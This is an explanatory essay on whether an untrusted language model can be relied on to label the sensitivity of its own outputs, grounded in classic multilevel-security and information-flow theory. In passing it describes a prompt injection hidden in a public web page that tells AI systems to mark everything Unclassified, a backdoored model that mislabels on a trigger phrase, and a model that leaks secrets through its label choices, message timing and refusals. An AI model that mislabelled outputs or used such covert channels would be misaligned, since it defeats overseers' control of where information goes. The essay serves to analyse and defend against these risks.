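# Can an untrusted AI model be relied on to label the sensitivity of its own outputs?

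## What a sensitivity label does and when a model counts as untrusted

A sensitivity label is a mark on a piece of data that shows who may receive it or how they must handle it. Examples include the word "Secret" stamped on a government file, a tag that keeps a spreadsheet inside a company, and a flag marking a chatbot's answer as dangerous. People assigned these labels for most of their history. Language models now write much of the text that needs labelling, and the cheapest way to label it is to ask the model that wrote it. A label that a model attaches to its own output is called a self-label.

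Whether people can rely on a model's labels for its own outputs depends on what they can assume about the model. In computer security, a program is untrusted when the argument for the system's security must not assume that the program behaves well. A program that has run for years without a fault can still be untrusted, because nobody has shown that it must continue to do so. The vocabulary for these arguments comes from the US military in the 1970s, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer.

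### Levels, compartments and the join

*A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) describes the system for paper documents that computers had to imitate. Information has one of four sensitivity levels: unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. A clearance records that investigators have vetted a person for material up to a certain level. A cleared person may read a document only if they also need it for their job. For some subjects, the authorities turn that need into a formal compartment, such as NUCLEAR. A full label is therefore a level plus a set of compartments, which may be empty. A reader needs clearance for the level and for every compartment.

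Labels of this kind have a partial order. A label with level *a* and compartments *C* is at least as restrictive as one with level *b* and compartments *D* exactly when *a* ≥ *b* and *C* contains all of *D*. Some pairs do not compare at all: neither "SECRET, NUCLEAR" nor "SECRET, NATO" is above the other. But any two labels have a join, the lowest label at least as restrictive as both:

(*a*, *C*) join (*b*, *D*) = (max(*a*, *b*), *C* ∪ *D*)

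The join of the NUCLEAR and NATO labels is "SECRET, NUCLEAR, NATO". It is the natural label for a document that draws on both sources, and a clerk or a computer can work it out without reading either one.

The join can be wrong, though. Landwehr illustrates this aggregation problem with a picture of the Statue of Liberty captioned "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon". The picture and caption could each be unclassified, but together they might be top secret. The opposite problem, sanitisation, is deciding when an editor has removed enough from a secret document to give the rest a lower label.

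### No read up, no write down

The move from paper to computers was hard because a program, unlike a pen, can leak information without its user's knowledge. The standard threat is the Trojan horse, which Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* defines as software with an invisible function that the user would not have chosen. Suppose an officer cleared for top secret opens a document in a viewer that somebody else wrote. The viewer displays the document correctly but also copies the text into an unclassified file, where the viewer's author, who has no clearance, can read it. A check on the officer's rights would not detect the leak, because the officer was entitled to read the document and to write unclassified files.

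*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) began the mathematical model that became the standard answer. In its developed form, the model has two basic rules. The first, "no read up", bars a program from reading data labelled above the clearance of the user it runs for. The second, "no write down", bars a program working at one level from writing to anything labelled lower. The second rule defeats the viewer because, while working at top secret, it cannot write to an unclassified file, even if nobody has discovered that it is malicious.

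The rule also stops harmless writing. If an officer reads a top secret report and then types a lunch menu in the same session, the menu is labeled top secret. According to Landwehr, the model's main problems lie in the many secure operations it forbids. Working systems therefore exempt some people and programs, called trusted downgraders, from the rule so that they can lower labels. The two rules give no protection against the downgraders' mistakes.

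The rules also leave some paths open. A covert channel carries information, in violation of the policy, through something that nobody meant for communication. In Landwehr's example, a program that has read a secret varies how often it moves data between memory and disk, and a second program measures the rate and decodes the secret. The first program never writes the secret to a file. A program can also hide a message in its legitimate output, for instance in the line spacing of a printout.

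### What has to work for the rules to hold

The reference monitor applies the rules by allowing or refusing each attempt by a program to access data. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force, requires the monitor to check every access, be protected from tampering, and provably enforce the policy. A monitor can be simple enough for such a proof because it compares labels without examining the content, but this also means it will release a secret that carries the wrong label.

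The trusted computing base is wider and consists of everything whose failure could break the policy, including the monitor and the hardware under it. Williams (1992), in *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems*, points out that a program may belong to the base merely because it assigns security levels to incoming data, or transforms data in a way that legitimately changes their level.

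If a model labels its own output and the label decides who receives that output, the model is part of the trusted computing base, even if its designers classify it as outside that base. They cannot also call it untrusted. They need either grounds for trusting its labels or a system in which a wrong label does no damage.

Bell and LaPadula's rules protect against disclosure. The MITRE report, by Kenneth Biba, addresses corruption, and its strict policy reverses the two rules. Every program *s* and every piece of data *o* gets an integrity level *i*. As Young states the rules in *Modeling Integrity*, *s* may read *o* only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*), and may write to *o* only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*). A program therefore can't read data less reliable than itself or alter data more reliable than itself. In a milder variant, the program may read less reliable data, but its own integrity level then drops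 to that of the data.

Labels are data that the monitor acts on, so they need high integrity. Biba's reasoning implies that a program that has just read a web page anyone can edit should not be allowed to write them.

### One assistant, three outputs

In one session, an assistant built on a language model might read a Secret file that gives the day a naval vessel leaves berth 4 of a port, and the port authority's public web page announcing berth closures. It might then write a summary of the web page, a memo that draws on both sources, and a yes-or-no answer to a question.

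The summary looks Unclassified from its content, but it is Secret under the no-write-down rule because the program that wrote it had read the Secret file. A person can check that every statement in the summary appears in the notice, but this does not show why the summary mentions berth 7 and leaves out berth 4. If the file influenced that choice, the summary carries information from the file. "Unclassified" is therefore right only if the file made no difference, which a reader cannot determine from the text alone. A summary written in a separate session that never opened the file would not raise this doubt.

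For the memo, the join of Secret and Unclassified is Secret. A system that records what the assistant has read can compute this without understanding the subject. A floating label, which rises as more sensitive data come in, would reach Secret automatically, though the rise can also leak information. The memo's true sensitivity may differ from the join. Secret is too high if the memo used only an unclassified paragraph of the file, since paragraphs in a classified document carry their own markings. It may be too low if the vessel's date and the closures together reveal something that neither reveals alone. Judging this takes someone who knows why the file is Secret, such as its author or a security officer. The assistant has the file's text but may never have been given the reasons.

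Yes-or-no answers are the hardest to label. Suppose the assistant is asked whether berth 4 will be free on Tuesday and answers "no". If the notice lists the berth as closed for repairs that day, the answer is public knowledge. If the notice does not mention berth 4, and the assistant answered "no" because the vessel sails on Wednesday, the answer reveals partial information about the Secret sailing date. The correct label differs between the two cases and cannot be determined from the word "no" alone. Landwehr shows the same effect in a single line of code, "if *x* then *y* := *z*", where information about *x* can reach *y* even when the assignment never runs.

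The label depends on how the assistant arrived at the answer. Self-labeling is attractive because the model seems well placed to report that. But its report is another output of the same untrusted program, which has by now read a web page that an outsider could have written.

### Accurate, intact, enforced

"Can we trust the label?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

A sensitivity label is accurate if it matches the actual sensitivity of the content. Williams distinguishes actual sensitivity from attributed sensitivity, the level that somebody has assigned. The aim is for an output to contain nothing whose actual sensitivity exceeds the output's label. A computer has only the attributed levels, so Williams substitutes an enforceable rule that no output may derive from data whose attributed level exceeds the output's label. This is a sensible trade, but it makes accuracy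 depend on whoever labelled the inputs. MITRE likewise acknowledges that its own guarantees hold only to the extent that people have assigned the levels properly.

Label integrity is separate from accuracy. A label has integrity if it is the one the authorised labeller assigned and it is still bound to the right data. If someone swaps the labels of the memo and the page summary, the memo goes out as Unclassified even though nobody misjudged either text. A stamp on paper stays on its page, but in a computer, Landwehr notes, recording a document's level may require a terminal handler, an editor, a file system and a disk handler to work together, all written by different people. A digital signature can tie a label to a text and show who assigned it, but it doesn't make the label more accurate, since a model can also sign a wrong label.

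A label protects information only if something acts on it. If a mail server forwards a memo headed "Secret" to anyone, the memo is unprotected even though its label is accurate and intact. Williams calls an access control "loose" if it governs only the container and "tight" if it follows the information into copies. Under a loose control, when a reader pastes one paragraph of the memo into an email, the label doesn't go with it.

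### Three grades of distrust

An untrusted model can fail in ways that differ a good deal in how hard they are to guard against.

The mildest case is a model that tries to label its outputs correctly but sometimes makes mistakes. Its errors may be frequent, but nobody has chosen them to defeat the system, so tests on representative material give a fair idea of how often it will fail in use.

A model is manipulated when an adversary has shaped its inputs. The port authority's web page might contain an instruction, hidden from human visitors, for AI systems to mark everything they write as Unclassified. A model's average error rate is a poor guide to how often it will fail under such attacks, because the adversary looks for inputs that make the model fail and supplies those.

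An uncooperative model may mislabel its outputs because someone trained it to mark certain material as harmless whenever a particular phrase appears. This resembles a trap-door in older software, a hidden piece of code that responds to a special input. The model may also mislabel because correct labels would interfere with a goal it is pursuing. In either case, good test results are weak evidence that its labels are reliable, since the model may label correctly in tests and differently in use.

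MITRE's report made a similar distinction for ordinary programs. It separates threats from outside a subsystem, such as false data or a malicious subroutine supplied to it, from threats inside, where the subsystem itself is malicious "or, more likely, incorrect". Designers of multilevel systems mostly didn't try to guess whether a program was malicious or incorrect. Lecture slides from the University of Oregon give the usual reasoning, which is that every program should be treated as untrusted, even when a trusted user runs it, because a third party may have supplied it and checking every program is impractical. This is prudent for a file viewer, but it may give up a lot of useful labelling when applied to a language model whose only fault is that it makes mistakes.

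### Labels for secrets and labels for dangerous content

The labels discussed so far protect secrets. AI developers also want labels that mark unsafe content, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. The two kinds of label look alike in a system but depend on different facts.

A secrecy label depends largely on where information came from. A navy ship's sailing date, for example, is an ordinary fact that is sensitive only because the navy has not released it. A safety label depends on what someone could do with the content. Working instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous whether they come from a classified file, a library book or the model's own reasoning.

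*Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides on Biba's model, notes that a program must read a confidential fact to leak it but can introduce bad data without reading any. Dangerous content is like bad data in this respect. An assistant that has never seen the Secret file, in training or in use, cannot leak the sailing date in it, so a record of what the assistant has read limits the secrets it can disclose. That record does not limit harm in the same way, because the assistant might use general knowledge of chemistry to write something that nobody should hand out, without having read any labelled source. A safety label therefore requires the model, another model or a person to judge the content itself.

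This division has exceptions. A safety label may depend on the recipient, since a vaccine laboratory can have good reason to receive information that a stranger should not. Secrecy labels can also require a judgement of content when sources are combined. Williams admits that the access rules ignore the possibility of a program producing information more highly classified than anything it read. In 1981 Landwehr worried that one database query could combine sources in ways that would be infeasible on paper. An assistant that writes a briefing from a hundred documents routinely combines sources, and when the combination reveals more than any one of the documents, the join of their labels is too low for the briefing.

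## What the theory of information flow proves about self-assigned labels

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists showed that a program that has read secrets and influences who receives its output can leak the secrets through the labels alone, without copying any of them or releasing a sensitive message. An assistant that labels its own outputs could leak secrets in the same way, even though its labels might be more accurate than joins, which come out too high for some outputs and too low for others.

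### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gave what became a standard definition of a system that keeps secrets, called noninterference. It means that nothing one group of users does affects what another group sees. In a military system, people at higher levels must not affect what people at lower levels see.

The formal version treats the system as a machine with a current state. Each command changes the state in a way that depends only on the state, the command and the user who gave it, and the state fixes what each user sees. Let *w* be any sequence of commands, each tagged with its user, and let view(*u*, *w*) be what user *u* sees after it. Let purge(*G*, *w*) be the same sequence with every command from group *G* deleted. Then *G* does not interfere with *u* exactly when

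view(*u*, *w*) = view(*u*, purge(*G*, *w*)) for every sequence *w*

The test compares each history with one in which the group did nothing. If *u* can ever tell the two apart, information has flowed from the group to *u*. The system is multilevel secure if, for every level, users at or below that level are free from interference by all other users.

To apply this to self-labels, suppose an officer can set a secret bit to 1, which otherwise stays at 0. The assistant reads the bit and writes a sentence from the port's public notice, "Berth 7 is open". It labels the sentence Unclassified if the bit is 1 and Secret if the bit is 0. The reference monitor delivers only Unclassified messages to a reader who has no clearance. The reader gets the sentence when the officer sets the bit, but gets nothing if we delete the officer's command from the history. Noninterference fails because the command changes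 what the reader sees.

The released sentence is public, true and the same every time. A censor who judged every released message by its text would rightly pass them all. The reader still learns the secret from the assistant's choice of label.

The argument generalises. For a fixed text, let *r*(*s*) be whether the label lets the message through when the secret is *s*. Noninterference requires *r*(*s*) to be the same for every *s*. A process that chose its own labels could meet this requirement if its choices did not depend on anything secret it had read, but we cannot assume that about an untrusted process.

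The same reasoning does allow one kind of self-label. Let *J* be the join of the labels on everything the assistant has read, and suppose the system labels each output "*J* join *m*", where *m* is the label the model proposes. A reader whose clearance does not cover *J* receives nothing, whatever the model proposes, and a reader whose clearance does cover *J* is already allowed to see all the sources. So if the labels on the sources are correct, the model's choice reveals nothing to anyone who isn't cleared to know it. An untrusted model can therefore safely raise a label above *J*, and the worst it can do is keep a message from someone who should have received it. The proof fails only if the model can lower a label below *J*.

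### One bit per message slot

If the assistant can release at most one harmless message in each time slot, and the reader sees only whether a message arrives, each slot has two possible outcomes. A run of *n* slots therefore has 2ⁿ possible patterns and can leak at most *n* bits.

A 128-bit encryption key therefore fits into 128 slots. At one slot a minute, the transfer takes two hours and eight minutes. If an outsider already knows the week in which the naval vessel sails, three slots are enough to send the day, because they give eight patterns for seven possible days.

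Rationing the messages helps less than one might expect. If the system lets the assistant release only one message in every 128 slots, the message can fall in any of those slots or not come at all. That makes 129 patterns, or about seven bits, which is still many times what is needed to reveal the sailing day, although leaking the key would now take 19 such periods. Any information hidden in the wording of the messages would be in addition to this.

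Refusals can also leak information. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, points out that a program with access to a confidential number could deliberately attempt that many forbidden operations. If the program's owner can later read the record of aborted operations, the owner can learn the number by counting them. A checker that blocks badly labelled messages and reports each one to somebody without clearance has the same weakness.

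### How a floating label leaks

Designers could stop the model from falsifying its labels by using floating labels, which it doesn't choose, but Denning showed that a change of label is itself a signal. When a file's label rises above a user's clearance, the file disappears from that user's view. If the program and the user have a prearranged code, the missing file can mean "0".

Leaks can also occur when no label visibly changes. Denning discusses a three-line program by J. S. Fenton. It uses a secret true-or-false value *a*, labelled High, and two ordinary variables, *b* and *c*, which start out false and labelled Low:

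1. Set *b* and *c* to false.
2. If *a* is false, set *c* to true.
3. If *c* is false, set *b* to true.

The system raises a variable's label whenever it writes to that variable under a condition that depends on High data.

| After step | When *a* is true | When *a* is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b* false, Low; *c* false, Low | *b* false, Low; *c* false, Low |
| 2 | No assignment: *c* false, Low | Assignment runs: *c* true, High |
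| 3 | Assignment runs: *b* true, Low | No assignment: *b* false, Low |

In both cases *b* ends up equal to the secret *a*, but its label is still Low. When *a* is true, step 2 writes nothing, so *c* keeps its Low label. But the lack of a write reveals that *a* is true, and step 3 copies this information into *b*. The system misses this leak because it doesn't track what the program would have done if the secret had been different.

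Denning's remedy is to analyse the program before it runs and to raise the label of *c* after step 2 whether or not the assignment happened. To do this, a compiler has to list every variable the program might have changed. That is feasible for a three-line program, but a language model has no comparable list of the sentences it would have written if the secret file had contained something else.

The same leak has turned up in real operating systems. Krohn and Tromer, in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, describe an attack on Asbestos, a research system in which a process's label rises when it receives a labelled message. A process that knows a secret wants to pass the bits "01" to an unlabelled partner. The attack runs as follows:

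1. The partner starts two unlabelled helpers, one for each bit, and writes down "00" as its first guess.
2. For each bit that is 0, the sender sends a message to the matching helper. The system raises that helper's label, so it can no longer write to the partner without raising the partner's label too. For each bit that is 1, the sender does nothing.
3. After an agreed delay, every helper that has heard nothing tells the partner to change its bit to 1.

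The partner now holds "01" and has no label. With *n* helpers, the pair moves *n* bits per delay, and Krohn and Tromer put the rate on Asbestos at kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, a 128-bit key would leak in about an eighth of a second. The kernel computes every label by its rules, so the leak does not depend on mislabelling.

In Krohn and Tromer's own system, Flume, a process's label changes only when the process asks, and it has to ask before the labelled message arrives. A helper must therefore decide in advance whether to accept secrets and lose the ability to write to its partner. Any process may add a protective tag to its own label, but removing the tag requires special permission. The sender can't tell whether the label check blocked its message. Under these rules, they proved noninterference for a model of Flume in which user programs may do almost anything. So Flume's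 processes assign their own labels, but a process without special permission can't remove a label it acquired by reading secrets.

### Accurate labels conflict with controlled flow

An accurate label has to vary with the content. If the content depends on a secret, so does the label, and anyone who sees the label or notices that a message is missing learns something about the secret. A fixed label reveals nothing, but it will be too high for much of the content it covers.

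Systems use labels both to control where information flows and to mark data accurately. In the 1992 US guide to security modelling, Williams writes that the conflict between these goals may be theoretically unavoidable in some situations. He adds that most floating-label policies make covert channels inevitable. The workstations he describes avoid the worst of this conflict by carrying two labels, a fixed one that controls access and a floating one that is only informational.

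In one of Williams's examples, a correct refusal reveals a secret. A user without clearance asks a database for every record containing the fact that Flight 127 is carrying bombs to the front. The system answers "access denied" because one of the matching records is classified, which confirms that the flight is carrying bombs. Williams's remedy is to redefine the question to cover only records at or below the user's level. The system then replies "no such records exist" whether or not a classified record exists.

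The question about berth 4 has a similar remedy. A separate component that sees only the public notice could answer any question the notice resolves and label the answer Unclassified. All other questions would go to the assistant, whose answers would be labeled Secret. Whether an uncleared person gets an answer would then depend only on the notice. The drawback is that an uncleared person gets no answer about a berth the notice omits, even if the Secret file has nothing on it either.

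### System Z

Bell and LaPadula's rules forbid reading up and writing down, but "up" and "down" depend on the labels at the time of each read or write. If labels can change freely, the rules don't restrict anything.

Confidence in the Bell-LaPadula model rested partly on the Basic Security Theorem, which states that a system that starts in a secure state stays secure if no step adds a forbidden access or keeps one that has become forbidden. In 1985, McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* showed that the theorem establishes little. McLean reversed the rule against writing down, so that a program could copy secrets into unclassified files (his example was the Washington Post), and proved the same theorem for the reversed rule. An analogous theorem holds for almost any definition of a secure state, including obviously bad ones.

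*Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) followed this with System Z, whose only action is to lower every user and file to the lowest level whenever a user asks for access to a file, and then grant the request. Nobody is then reading up or writing down, because only one level is left. Every state of System Z meets Bell and LaPadula's definition of security, even though every user can read every file.

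Some defenders replied that the model implicitly includes a tranquility condition, which forbids changing the label of anything in use. McLean answered that the original text never mentions this condition and that one of its rules violates it. He also thought that a model with no exceptions to tranquility would be too restrictive to be practical. Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, objected that a criticism of the model had confused modelling in the scientific sense, where a model is an abstraction for studying a problem, with a different sense from the foundations of mathematics and logic. Bell's point about what models are for is fair, but it doesn't make free relabelling any safer. Later work states tranquility explicitly, either in a strong form, where labels never change while the system runs, or in a weak form, where they never change in a way that violates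 the security policy.

McLean's own fix was to define a secure action as well as a secure state. Under his definition, a level may change only if every access open at the time stays legal under the new level and nothing else changes in the same step. This rules out System Z, which changes everything at once. But it would allow a version that first lowers the label of a file nobody has open and then, in a separate step, lets an uncleared user with the owner's permission read it. McLean's definition does not restrict who may lower a label or why, so a separate rule about downgrading is needed.

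To control a self-labelling assistant, the system must freeze the labels on existing files and also keep the label on anything new the assistant writes at or above the join of the labels on everything it has read. Otherwise, the assistant could copy a paragraph from the Secret file into a new file and label that file Unclassified, which would lower the paragraph's label without changing the original file's.

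Strict tranquility, the rule that labels must not change, can make labels inaccurate. Williams gives the example of a ship whose location is unclassified in a US port but classified when the ship is fifty miles from Tripoli. The correct label depends on the location and changes as the ship moves, which strict tranquility forbids.

### Who may influence a release

Working systems have to lower some labels, so part of the theory deals with controlled exceptions. Goguen and Meseguer thought it unnecessarily dangerous to exempt a "trusted process" from the policy altogether. Their framework can instead specify that high-level users affect low-level ones only through a named set of commands, such as an officer's command to release a document. This restricts which commands can release information but not what they release, so an assistant that controls the release command can send anything through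 it.

In 2001 Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed a condition on such exceptions, called robust declassification. Its idea is that an attacker may not influence what the system releases. Compare an attacker who only watches the system with one who also tampers with whatever is within reach. The system is robust if tampering never helps the attacker tell apart two secrets that look the same to somebody who only watches. Write obs(*a*, *s*) for what the attacker observes under attack *a* when the secret is *s*, and write 0 for no attack. Then:

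if obs(0, *s*) = obs(0, *s*′), then obs(*a*, *s*) = obs(*a*, *s*′) for every attack *a*

Suppose the harbour office tells the assistant to publish a weekly count of the naval vessels in port, taken from the Secret file. Outsiders learn that number, as the office intended. But the system is not robust if an outsider can hide an instruction in the port's web page that makes the assistant also publish the number leaving on Wednesday, because the outsider can then distinguish two schedules with the same weekly total.

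An assistant that proposes its own downgrades is vulnerable to this attack once it has read text that an outsider could have written, unless something keeps that text from affecting the proposal. Human approval restores robustness only if the person decides what to release on the basis of trusted information. If the outsider has shaped the list of proposed releases, a person who picks from it is still releasing what the outsider put there.

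Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the idea to language-model agents. One of their policies permits a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if no untrusted data has influenced it. They note that without a check on who receives the data, this policy amounts to a form of robust declassification. Any release then happens in a trusted context, and they assume it is intentional.

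That assumption is weaker for a language model than for an ordinary program. Costa and colleagues note that models misread their users' intentions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data are trustworthy. The condition also doesn't protect against a model that mislabels outputs to pursue its own goal, because no outsider needs to influence such a model. Nor does robustness ensure that a release is wise, since a system that publishes the sailing date every Monday, whatever anyone does, is robust.

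### Explicit secrecy

Full noninterference is very restrictive for an agent that uses many tools. Costa and colleagues point out that once the agent has used any tool that may read a secret, it would essentially be barred from using any tool that may write to a public place. They designed their system, FIDES, to provide a weaker property called explicit secrecy.

Take one run of the agent and summarise its effect on stored data as a function *g*. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two possible states of the stored data, and write *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ if their public parts are identical. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every run,

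if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂)

In other words, if someone replays the same actions on data with different secrets, the public part comes out the same. This rules out copying the sailing date from the Secret file to a public page, since a replay with another date would put different text on the page.

Because the definition holds the sequence of actions fixed, it ignores what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of sequence. Suppose the assistant reads the Secret file, then posts "Berth 7 is open" on a public board if the vessel sails on Wednesday and posts nothing otherwise. Both runs satisfy explicit secrecy, because replaying the run with the post puts the same sentence on the board whatever the file contains, and replaying the run without it always leaves the board unchanged. But anybody who knows the assistant's rule for posting can look at the board and learn whether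 the vessel sails on Wednesday. A yes-or-no answer about berth 4 can leak information in the same way, because the file's contents can determine which of two fixed words appears.

Explicit secrecy therefore permits the message-slot channel, and 128 posts can still carry a key. Costa and colleagues accept this as a trade-off between security and usability. The trade-off looks reasonable when the threat is a planted instruction to email a document to a stranger, since that attack copies the data directly, but much less so if the model may be working with someone outside who knows the code.

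### Aggregation and inference

Noninterference takes the labels on the inputs as given. If someone can work out a secret from inputs all labeled Unclassified, the system may satisfy the definition and still reveal it. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly exclude this problem.

Williams distinguishes aggregation, which Landwehr's Statue of Liberty picture illustrated, from inference. In his example of aggregation, the locations of individual soldiers may be unclassified while the total troop strength in an area is classified. In inference, a reader combines what the system provides with other knowledge to derive something the data did not contain. For example, if an order's total cost and price per item are unclassified but the quantity is classified, a reader can divide the cost by the price to get the quantity. Similarly, if a bank's customer list shows only one person in a town, the total of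 all balances in that town reveals that person's private balance.

One way to handle aggregation is to replace the join with a function *g* that assigns a level to every set of items. (This *g* has nothing to do with the one in the previous section.) Williams gives two conditions that it should meet. Adding items should never lower the level, and if *g*(*A*) ≤ *g*(*B*), then adding the same items *C* to both sets should preserve the order:

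*g*(*A* ∪ *C*) ≤ *g*(*B* ∪ *C*)

The ordinary join meets both conditions but still gives the wrong label in the troop example, because the join of any number of Unclassified labels is Unclassified. Someone who understands the subject has to assign the higher labels to combinations of documents, and a hundred documents have about 10³⁰ subsets, too many to label one by one. Another approach is to keep a record of each user's queries, release the first few items freely and classify the rest. The right label for a sentence then depends on what that user has already received.

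Inference can also leave an item with no lowest safe label. Williams's abstract example can be applied to the port. Suppose the item is "a tug is booked for berth 4 on Wednesday" and there are four compartments, CREW, ROUTE, FUEL and CARGO. People cleared only for CREW could combine the booking with the crew list to work out the vessel's route, and people cleared only for FUEL could combine it with the fuel order to work out the cargo. Neither group is allowed to know what it could work out. Everybody else with a clearance holds either CREW and ROUTE, or FUEL and CARGO, or all four.

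The label {CREW, ROUTE} is safe because everyone who can read the item is cleared to know the route, and any of them who could work out the cargo is cleared for that too. The label {FUEL, CARGO} is safe for a similar reason. Neither label is lower than the other, and they share no compartments, so the only label below both is the empty set. But with that label, people cleared only for CREW or only for FUEL could read the item, which the label was meant to prevent.

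Therefore, no model, however capable or honest, can correctly follow an instruction to "use the lowest safe label" in this case. Someone has to decide whether the crew planners or the fuel planners need the booking more. Even finding the safe labels requires knowing what each group of readers already has, which isn't in the item's text.

### What the theorems assume

Goguen and Meseguer's machine is deterministic, so the same commands always produce the same view. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same history can lead to different outputs. Costa and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the model is a deterministic function. Requiring only that the same outputs remain possible whatever the secret is would be too weak. Suppose that the assistant posts its berth 7 sentence with 99 per cent probability if the vessel sails on Wednesday and with 1 per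 cent probability if it does not. Posting and silence are both possible in either case, so the assistant meets the requirement. Yet if the two cases are equally likely, each slot still carries about 0.92 bits of information about the secret. A sound definition for a model that samples its words has to compare probabilities.

A definition of information flow also has to specify what counts as an input. McLean concludes in *Security Models and Information Flow* that treating cause and effect properly in such definitions requires counting programs as explicit inputs to the system. For an assistant, the program includes the trained model. If its developers trained it on the Secret file, it can leak the sailing date in a session where it opens only the public notice, and a record of what it read in that session would not include the source of the leak.

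Most of these proofs leave out time and hardware. Denning excludes signals sent by varying the load on the system. Krohn and Tromer's model has no processor, memory or disk, so their proof can't rule out leaks through them. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the length of network packets. The limit of one bit per message slot also depends on ignoring timing. If the reader can distinguish sixteen arrival times within a slot, there are seventeen possible outcomes, including "no message", and the slot can carry slightly more than four bits.

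The results also concern the worst case, establishing whether a leak is possible. That is the right question about a model that may be hostile, but it gives little guidance about one that is merely fallible. A model that mislabels one output in a million because it misread a paragraph fails noninterference, just as a model that transmits a key does. The 128 bits in 128 slots are a maximum, and a sender reaches it only by following a code that the reader knows. A model that makes honest mistakes follows no such code, so the pattern of its labels may reveal almost nothing. One honest mistake could still release the whole sailing schedule in plain text. Theorems about information flow don't include error rates, so the frequency of such mistakes has to be measured.

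Safety labels fall mostly outside the theory, since a system that hands nerve agent instructions to everyone who asks can satisfy noninterference perfectly.

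## What military multilevel systems learned about labels and downgrading

Starting in the late 1960s, engineers built computers for the US military that held data at several classification levels at once, and by the early 1990s they had documented the results at length. Their programs couldn't interpret a document's contents, but the engineers still had to decide which labels a secure system could rely on and who could lower them. Anyone who lets a language model label its own outputs has to make the same decisions.

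### The Orange Book's rules for labels

The US Department of Defense published criteria for evaluating secure computers in 1983 and adopted them as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. People called the document the Orange Book, after the colour of its cover. It grades systems from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Labels become compulsory at B1, and the main rules are these:

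- Each label must accurately represent the level of the file or program it belongs to.
- When data leave for a tape or a communication line that carries several levels, the label must travel with them. On a tape it has to sit on the same physical medium, and on a line the protocol must pair every label unambiguously with its data.
- The system must mark the beginning and end of every printout and, by default, the top and bottom of every page. If somebody overrides these marks, the system must be able to record it.
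- When data arrive without a label, the system must get one from an authorised user.

The label on a printout shows the highest level of anything in it and exactly the compartments involved, a combination called the join of the contents' labels.

The first rule, under the heading "Label Integrity", uses "accurately" to mean that the label matches the level the system has on record. A system can therefore satisfy the rule even if a clerk entered the wrong level.

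Under the last rule, an authorised person, not the program that produced the data, supplies the missing label, and the system must be able to log it. Williams describes how specially authorised users can reduce this work by writing labelling rules into the design of a database. A rule might treat manufacturers' names as unclassified in general but classify the name of the company that builds a particular spy plane. Such rules prevent some clerical errors, but somebody has to foresee the cases, and Williams reported in 1992 that nobody had yet developed a general approach.

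### Two labels on every file

In the 1980s, the Defense Intelligence Agency and MITRE designed the Compartmented Mode Workstation, a computer for intelligence analysts, to stop analysts' reports from ending up with labels that were too high. John Woodward of MITRE explains the problem in a position paper in NIST's workshop proceedings, *Security Labels for Open Systems* (1990).

An analyst's report may draw on many sources with different labels. If every file has a fixed label, the analyst must choose the report's label before starting work. If the label is too low, the analyst can't open some of the sources. If it is too high, somebody must downgrade the finished report before people outside the agency can use it, and by then it may be hard to tell which label is right.

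Some markings are also hard to express as fixed labels. "NOFORN" means that foreign nationals may not have the document, but the originator can make exceptions. If a system treats NOFORN as a compartment, it either rules out exceptions or needs a new compartment for each exception.

The workstation therefore gave each file and each running program two labels:

| | Fixed label | Information label |
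|---|---|---|
| Describes | The file or program as a container | The data now inside it |
| On creation | Copied from the creator | Unclassified, because there is no data yet |
| When data flow in | Stays the same | Rises to the join |
| Decides access | Yes | No |

Write *F*(*x*) for the fixed label of *x* and *I*(*x*) for the level and compartments in its information label. When an operation would move data from *x* to *y*, the system takes two steps:

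1. It refuses unless *F*(*x*) ≤ *F*(*y*).
2. If it allows the operation, it replaces *I*(*y*) with *I*(*x*) join *I*(*y*).

The information label can never rise above the fixed one. If *I*(*x*) ≤ *F*(*x*) and *I*(*y*) ≤ *F*(*y*) before the operation, then step 1 ensures that both information labels, and therefore their join, are at or below *F*(*y*).

In Woodward's example, an analyst works at Top Secret with compartments A, B and C, and finds that the report needs nothing from C. The finished report has the fixed label "Top Secret, A, B, C", but its information label lists only the codewords for A and B. The analyst can then lower the fixed label, using the information label as a "downgrading hypothesis", in Woodward's term. The hypothesis can be too cautious because the system combines labels whenever a program reads a file. If the analyst had opened a C source, found nothing useful and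 closed it, C would still appear in the information label of whatever that program wrote next.

The information label can also be too low. Denning proved that floating labels can leak information, and Williams acknowledges that a program exploiting this could make information labels wrong. He adds that it could not violate the access policy, because only the fixed labels enforce that policy. Suppose a Trojan horse in the analyst's word processor copies a paragraph from compartment C into the report without raising the information label. The report now looks less sensitive than it is, so a reader might quote the paragraph to someone who isn't cleared for it. But the fixed label still lists C, so everyone who can open the file is cleared for the paragraph.

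That protection ends when somebody acts on the hypothesis. If the analyst removes C from the fixed label because the information label omits it, the paragraph reaches people who are not cleared for it. The design moves the risk from every access to downgrading, which happens much less often and gives a person a chance to check.

### A self-label as a hypothesis

A language model's self-label could take the place of the workstation's information label. The system would set the fixed label to the join of the labels on everything the model had read, and the self-label would travel with the output as a description. In the port example, the assistant's summary of the public notice would stay Secret but carry the note "Unclassified, based only on the port authority's notice". A security officer looking for material to release could start with outputs that carry such notes. A wrong note would waste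 the officer's time or leave a harmless summary at Secret, but it would not lead to a disclosure unless the officer approved the release.

The officer has less reason to believe the self-label than the workstation's information label, because the model writes the self-label itself, whereas trusted software computed the information label from the labels of the data that each program read. But the self-label can include details that a join of labels can't provide, such as which source each sentence came from, and the officer can check those against the documents.

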